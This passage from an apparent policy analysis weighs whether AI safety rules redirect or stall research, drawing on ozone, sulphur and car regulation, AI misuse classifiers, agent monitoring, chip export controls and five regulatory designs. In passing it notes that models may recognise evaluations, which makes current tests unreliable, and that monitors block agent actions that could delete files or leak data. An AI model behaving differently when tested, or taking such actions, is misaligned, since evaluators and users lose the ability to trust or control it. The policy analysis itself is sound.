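The strong version of this argument requires safety research to earn back the cost of the rule. Car makers' experience suggests this depends on the customers. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in its 1956 safety campaign and gained no competitive edge, while Volvo later built one of the best-known brands in the industry on safety.

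AI laboratories have recently taken several safety measures that give some idea of the drawbacks and benefits. Because the measures were all voluntary, they show what is possible but not what effect a law would have.

Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, now need far less computing power. The version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer users. Anthropic put the figure for its successor, announced in January 2026, at about 1%. The newer system first checks activity inside the model, which takes little extra computation because the model produces that activity anyway. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier.

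A hypothetical laboratory that earns $50 billion a year and spends $10 billion on computing power to serve its customers would pay $2.37 billion a year to run the older classifier and about $100 million to run the newer one. The research therefore saves it more than $2.2 billion a year, but the laboratory is still $100 million worse off than with no classifier unless the safeguard brings in business. Ignoring the cost of serving extra customers, it would need about 0.2% more revenue to break even, compared with 4.7% for the older classifier. A few cautious banks or hospitals could provide that 0.2%, so the strong version of the argument is plausible for a safeguard this cheap.

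The benefits of Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents are harder to estimate. According to IT之家, the company's real-time system blocked about one in every 47,000 of the more than one billion agent actions it analysed in August 2026, or over 20,000 in total. That count doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have been harmful. The system may have been worthwhile if many would have deleted files or leaked data, but if most were harmless, it mainly caused interruptions.

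OpenAI's monitoring is more expensive, adding about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company said it would not pass this on to customers. If the system covered a quarter of a laboratory's research and the laboratory could not get more chips, total research would fall by nearly 5%. OpenAI may consider this worthwhile after the attack on Hugging Face, since another incident could cost it far more. But most of the benefit would come from avoiding harm rather than improving products.

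Some safety measures are meant to reduce a capability. Suppose a laboratory removes cyberattack material from a new model's training, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If the previous model scored 30%, the new one keeps five sixths of the improvement, so the measure reduces the capability only modestly and gives only modest protection. Security teams use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems, so the model would also be less useful to some legitimate customers.

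Companies choose the voluntary measures that suit them best, so these examples probably make safety research look cheaper than it would be under a law. A rule would also force laboratories to take measures they had considered and rejected. Some of those would turn out to be worth more than they cost, as Porter expected, and laboratories had simply overlooked their value. But laboratories will have rejected many others because they cost too much or made the product worse.

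## Conditions under which a rule redirects research instead of stalling it

Whether a safety law leads laboratories to safeguards they had overlooked, or only adds to their costs, depends partly on how lawmakers design it. Six conditions seem to matter most:

1. A safer alternative exists or is within reach.
2. The rule forces firms to change, but they are able to meet it.
3. It sets a goal and leaves the method open.
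4. Its timetable is predictable.
5. It covers close rivals.
6. Public money supports the research it favours.

All six conditions have exceptions, but a rule that meets most of them is more likely to redirect research than to stall it.

CERRE gave a similar but shorter list of conditions in September 2026. It asks whether regulation suits the activity, whether the rule is strict enough but not too strict, whether firms have a plausible way to change over, and whether the design is flexible. Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project "support and/or input", as did several public regulators, though CERRE says that none of them is responsible for the contents. Flexible rules would suit those companies, but other parts of the paper would not, such as CERRE's warning that large incumbents may use the debate about competitiveness to attack rules that promote competition. CERRE also admits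 that very little research has tested the Porter hypothesis on digital regulation, so most of the evidence for the six conditions comes from research on pollution rules.

### An alternative within reach

In 1987, high-income countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade. A popular explanation is that the cuts were easy because industry already had substitutes.

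*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested that explanation. It counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared these counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987. After the agreement, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

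Patenting of substitutes climbed gradually after countries signed the agreement. If firms had been hiding finished substitutes, they would have patented them immediately. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but they still had to learn how toxic the substitutes were and how to adapt refrigerators and factories to use them.

A rule may prompt little research if a substitute is already available. When the United States banned CFCs in spray cans from 1978, manufacturers could switch to cheap replacements such as pump sprays, and research on the 14 molecules did not increase. Calel writes that earlier permit schemes, including those for ozone-depleting chemicals, mostly spread techniques that already existed. That claim conflicts with Dugoua's account of the 1990s, but it fits the first reductions in CFCs, many of which came from recycling and more careful use.

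An AI safety rule could spread the use of misuse classifiers without much new research, because they already work. Researchers also have several promising approaches to keeping a highly capable model under control, but they can't predict the success of any of them as well as chemists could predict the behaviour of a molecule that closely resembled a CFC.

### A target that binds but that firms can meet

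CERRE reports that studies have often found an inverted U-shaped relationship between a rule's strictness and innovation. A lax rule creates paperwork without changing what firms do, while one that is far too strict makes them give up and leave the market.

The Montreal Protocol began near the middle of that range, with a 50% cut required by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban. Dugoua argues that the first target reflected what industry expected to achieve if it invested enough in research. That research then lowered the expected cost of further cuts, so governments could agree on stricter ones.

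The American market in sulphur permits did not tighten in this way. Its target stayed the same, although new evidence on health favoured a stricter one. Analysts had expected a permit to emit one ton to cost $250 to $350 in the first phase, but the price soon fell to around $100. Deregulation of the railways had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal, and power companies found other unexpected ways to cut emissions. A study by Margaret Taylor, summarised by Berkeley Lab, found that companies cancelled significant investments in clean technology and that patenting fell to levels last seen around 1970.

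Low-carbon patenting rose under Europe's carbon market even while permits were very cheap, perhaps because firms expected the price to rise. A modest first rule can therefore prompt research if firms believe a stricter one will follow. California's SB 53 could work this way, but only if laboratories expect the state or Congress to add a demanding standard later.

### A goal instead of a method

The sulphur rules also allow an unusually direct comparison between prescribing a method and leaving the choice to companies. From 1977, federal law required most new coal-burning power stations to install a scrubber that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. Congress did not want the stations to switch to cleaner coal instead, because it wanted to protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal. The 1990 law dropped the scrubber requirement and let companies choose how to cut their emissions, or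 buy permits instead.

In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) matched patents with data on 180 scrubbers. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. Patents from the 1990s made them both cheaper to run and better at removing sulphur. Only 17% of the scrubbers installed under the 1977 rule exceeded the 90% removal standard, while 73% of those installed under the 1990 law removed at least 95%.

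Suppose a power station produces 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year before cleaning. An invention that raises removal from 90% to 95% keeps another 500 tons out of the air. The station would have gained nothing from the invention under the 1977 rule, but $50,000 a year with permits at $100 a ton.

The comparison probably makes the permit system look somewhat better than it was. After 1990 a company could avoid scrubbers, so the companies that still built them were probably those with the most to gain from very good ones. Letting companies choose their method also changed the purpose of the research but did not increase the amount.

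Haščič, Johnstone and Kalamova (2009), in *Environmental Policy Flexibility, Search and Innovation*, tried to separate the effects of flexible and strict environmental rules on patenting across 73 countries. They compared executives' survey ratings of their own country's rules, from 1 to 7 on each quality, with counts of patents on air, water and waste technology from 2001 to 2003. Their estimates imply that a country rated one point more flexible had about 2.4 times as many patents as an otherwise similar country, and a country rated one point stricter had about 1.4 times as many. But countries differed less in flexibility than in strictness. For a typical difference between countries, the increases were about 72% for flexibility and 57% for strictness.

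This evidence is preliminary, as Haščič and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with strict regulation also tended to have flexible regulation, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and the ratings were only executives' impressions. Their main test is also less convincing than its raw coefficients suggest. The coefficient for a combined score of strictness and flexibility is 73% larger than the one for strictness alone, but only about 14% larger after adjusting for the measures' different scales.

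A rule can also leave the method too open if firms cannot tell whether they have reached the goal, as often happened under the GDPR. CERRE recommends guidance that works as a safe harbour, so that a firm that follows it can be sure of complying, but a firm that uses another method is not presumed to be in breach. CERRE is inconsistent about how this should work in AI. The Commission plans to scrutinise laboratories more closely if they do not sign the EU's code of practice. CERRE objects that this brings back prescriptive rules "through the back door", but later recommends the same plan as a way to reward cooperation.

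A narrow rule may also prompt the wrong kind of innovation. *Regulation and Innovation*, by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, distinguishes innovation that helps a firm comply with a broad rule from innovation that helps it get around a narrow one. An AI law that named one test might lead laboratories to train models to do well on that test.

### A predictable timetable

*Environmental Policy Design Characteristics and Technological Innovation* (Johnstone, Haščič and Kalamova, 2010) uses patent data to examine which features of policy favour environmental invention. A later presentation, *Environmental Policy Design for Technological Innovation and Economic Growth* (Johnstone and Haščič, 2012), names stringency, flexibility and predictability. Its evidence on predictability comes from public research budgets. Larger budgets were associated with more environmental patents, and more volatile budgets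 with fewer.

Uncertainty can delay even a good investment. Suppose a laboratory could spend $100 million on a testing system that would save it $240 million if a proposed law passed and nothing if it failed. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, building now has an expected gain of $20 million. Waiting for the vote and building only if the law passes has an expected gain of $70 million, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $50 million. If the law were certain to pass, the laboratory would gain $140 million by building at once.

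Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, argue that uncertainty harms innovation more consistently than regulation does. In one study they cite, the first medical device in a new category spent about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones, and the delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance. Their other examples range from nanomedicine to monetary policy, so they support a general tendency better than a prediction about AI. Vinals Musquera and Brennen add that President Trump's order against state AI laws could disrupt innovation, because companies do not know which of those laws will survive.

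A rule can redirect research without a fixed timetable. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol twice in its first five years, and research kept growing. Firms could not know the exact targets in advance, but they could see that the rules were becoming stricter. Postponements are more harmful. Lawmakers delayed parts of the EU's AI Act because industry-led technical standards were not ready, and CERRE fears that companies will now work slowly on standards to delay other rules. The concern is reasonable, though CERRE's example does not support it. CERRE suggests that carmakers spent the long transition to Europe's ban on combustion engines cheating on emissions tests, but Volkswagen's cheating came to light in 2015, six years before the Commission proposed the ban.

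### Rivals under the same rule

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with the chemicals. A country therefore had little to gain by staying out and selling cheap CFCs to everyone else. Dugoua considers this enforcement a main reason firms took the agreement seriously.

Europe's carbon market redirected research even though it didn't cover many similar plants, probably because permits were too cheap to give unregulated competitors much of an advantage. Broad coverage probably matters more when a rule is more expensive to follow. A Chinese laboratory that sells only in China gains almost nothing when its American rivals have to publish safety frameworks, but it would gain a great deal if they had to stop training new models.

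### Public money for distant technologies

Johnstone and Haščič estimated what it would take to raise the number of inventions in two kinds of car by 1%.

| To get 1% more inventions | Public research spending per country | Or fuel price |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Up 14%, from $23 million to $26 million a year | Up 63%, from $0.80 to $1.30 |
| Hybrid cars | Up 53%, from $23 million to $35 million a year | Up 5%, from $0.80 to $0.84 |

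Hybrids were already close to competing with ordinary cars, so a small rise in fuel prices made them worth improving. Electric cars were further from the market and needed public research money. Johnstone, Haščič and Popp (2009), in *Renewable Energy Policies and Technological Innovation*, found a similar pattern in 25 countries. Broad policies, such as tradable certificates for renewable energy, mostly encouraged invention in technologies that could nearly compete with fossil fuels. Using the World Trade Organization's database of environmental measures, Bellelli and Xu (2022) found that green innovation responded most to research spending and intellectual property protection.

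Ozone regulation is again the exception. Dugoua knows of no public programme that paid for research on CFC substitutes. The chemical companies had a large market to protect and a fairly clear idea of what to look for.

In AI, misuse classifiers are probably more like hybrid cars, because laboratories can use them immediately and customers may value them. Research on controlling systems that do not exist yet is more like electric cars. A rule alone may draw little money into it, so governments would have to fund it or promise to buy the results.

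### A hard case: American chip controls

American export controls on advanced AI chips show what happens when a government takes away something that research needs, although they are not safety rules. They meet few of the six conditions. Chinese laboratories cannot comply by making their models safer, their American rivals can still buy the chips, and the United States has changed the controls repeatedly.

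Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The Business Times then reported, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these rented chips.

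This would be a severe slowdown, but it is a forecast from unnamed sources about a complete loss of access, and Moonshot has not yet experienced such a delay. If there were fewer releases, each might also contain larger improvements, so the rate of progress could fall by less than half.

The best evidence of redirection comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. DeepSeek has therefore put real work into adapting its software to Chinese chips. But running a finished model is a different task from training a new one, and the announcement does not show that Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's for training.

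The two reports are compatible. Using Huawei chips to serve customers could free a laboratory's scarce Nvidia chips for research. If a laboratory used 40 of its 100 Nvidia chips to serve customers and the rest for research, moving all its customer traffic to Huawei chips would increase its research computing power by two thirds. The controls therefore seem likely to slow the training of new models while redirecting engineers towards domestic chips.

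When a rule restricts an input, researchers look for substitutes or ways to use less of it, as AI inventors did under the GDPR, but none of this redirected work is safety research. A cap on computing power for AI training would probably push laboratories towards work on more efficient training methods, which is capability research.

### Five designs for AI rules

By November 2026, proposals for new American laws ranged from security requirements to a ban on superintelligence. Ben Lorica (2026) reviewed many of them in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He supports some of them, even though he considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and is wary of new regulation.

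The table compares five designs with what would happen without them. The predictions are judgements based on the six conditions and the older industries, since nobody has measured these effects in frontier AI.

| Design | Capability research | Safety research | Location | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Down by less than 1% | Up slightly | No change | High, but medium for safety research |
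| Required evaluation by outsiders | Down by 1% to 3% | Up moderately, mostly in testing | Little change | Medium |
| Liability | Little change, but some later releases | Up for traceable harms, hardly at all for catastrophes | Some suppliers stop serving AI firms | Medium, but low for catastrophes |
| Licence before release | Down slightly, with releases weeks or months late | Up if laboratories know how to pass | Some models come out abroad first | High for late releases, low for research |
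| Cap or pause on training | Down sharply, as intended | Up for a year or two, then unclear | Strong pull towards countries outside the rule | High for capability research if governments enforce it, low for the rest |

Disclosure rules take little work to follow and let laboratories choose their own methods, but they barely change what laboratories do, because laboratories already publish most of what the law requires. Disclosure could still have a larger effect than expected, as it did when American factories had to report their toxic releases. The prediction that disclosure will be a small burden would be wrong if laboratories' records showed that it took more than 1% of their researchers' time, or if a laboratory withdrew a model from California to avoid it.

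**Evaluation by outsiders** constrains a laboratory more, because it can no longer assess its own work. It should increase research on testing, since current tests are unreliable and models may recognise them. Capability research would lose mainly the chips that tests use and the time that senior researchers spend with evaluators. The effect depends heavily on who pays the evaluators. Lorica points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that gave their bad mortgage securities top ratings. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with a long tradition of testing how products fail. The prediction that outside evaluation redirects research instead of stalling it would have failed if, after two years of Illinois's compulsory audits, laboratories were putting no more effort into research on testing than they would have without them,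 or if releases regularly waited more than a month for an auditor.

**Liability** sets a clear goal of avoiding harm and leaves the method open. Its timetable is the least predictable of the five because nobody knows when or how a court will rule. Lawsuits over medical devices delayed products rather than research, and drove some suppliers away. In a catastrophe, a court cannot make a laboratory pay more than it has. If a laboratory is worth $200 billion and an accident does $1 trillion of damage, other people bear at least $800 billion of the loss unless someone has insured it. Some proposals would make insurance compulsory, but Lorica doubts that insurers can price a risk with so little history. The prediction about capability research would be refuted if research fell clearly at laboratories that faced major lawsuits, compared with rivals that did not. The pessimistic prediction about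 catastrophes would be refuted if insurers offered much lower premiums to laboratories with better safeguards and those laboratories then did more safety research.

**A licence before release** would be the strictest of the four designs that do not restrict training. CERRE describes work by the legal scholars Larouche and Yu, who expect firms under such a system to concentrate on inventions that are likely to pass. Firms could do more safety research, but they could also favour small improvements over new kinds of model. If licences normally took three months and AI followed the pattern of medical devices, the first laboratory to apply with a new kind of model would wait about four months. If the standard required proof that nobody can yet provide, releases would stop. This would affect customers more than research, since laboratories could still use their models internally. The prediction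 about delay would be wrong if models reached the public just as soon in countries that required a licence as in similar countries that did not.

Some proposals go further and restrict internal use. One would require three to nine months of public use before a laboratory could use a model in its own research. Lorica doubts that this would help, because public use may not reveal what a model does when it has access to a laboratory's training systems. The requirement would also slow capability research much more than an ordinary licence would. He considers short delays to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise.

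**A cap or pause on training** is meant to slow capability research, so a slowdown would not count against it. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement is one example. Lorica asks how a law would define recursive self-improvement. It is unclear, for example, whether a coding agent that speeds up part of the training process should count. A cap on computing power is easier to define but loosens as methods improve. If researchers doubled training efficiency every year, then after three years a fixed cap would permit a model that had originally needed eight times as much computing power.

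During a pause, safety research could probably advance for a while without newer models. Researchers can study how existing models work, improve safeguards and design better tests, and some laboratories hold unreleased models that few outsiders have examined. A pause could also free computing power for this work. At Anthropic in July, safety accounted for about 6% of research computing power. At that share, moving a sixteenth of the rest to safety would roughly double it.

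Some dangers may appear only in more capable models. OpenAI could not have tested whether Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber risk before building it, and older models that did not recognise tests were of little use for studying models that do. If a rule stopped laboratories from training stronger models, researchers might, after a year or two, be perfecting safeguards for models that no longer resembled the next ones. A possible compromise is to let laboratories train a few stronger models under tight security for safety research only, but a laboratory could also learn a great deal about capabilities from them.

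After a pause, evaluators could test whether safety research can advance without newer models by applying the safeguards developed during the pause to the next generation of models. If most of the safeguards still worked, that would be good evidence that it can. If most failed, the extra safety research would have achieved much less than its volume suggested.

The greatest weakness of a national pause is that laboratories can move their training abroad. A laboratory barred from training a new model at home has a much stronger reason to do so than one that only has to publish a framework. Like the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement could restrict trade with countries that stayed out, in this case trade in chips and AI services. The prediction that training would move abroad would be wrong if several countries with large data centres stayed out of such an agreement and still attracted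 no extra training.
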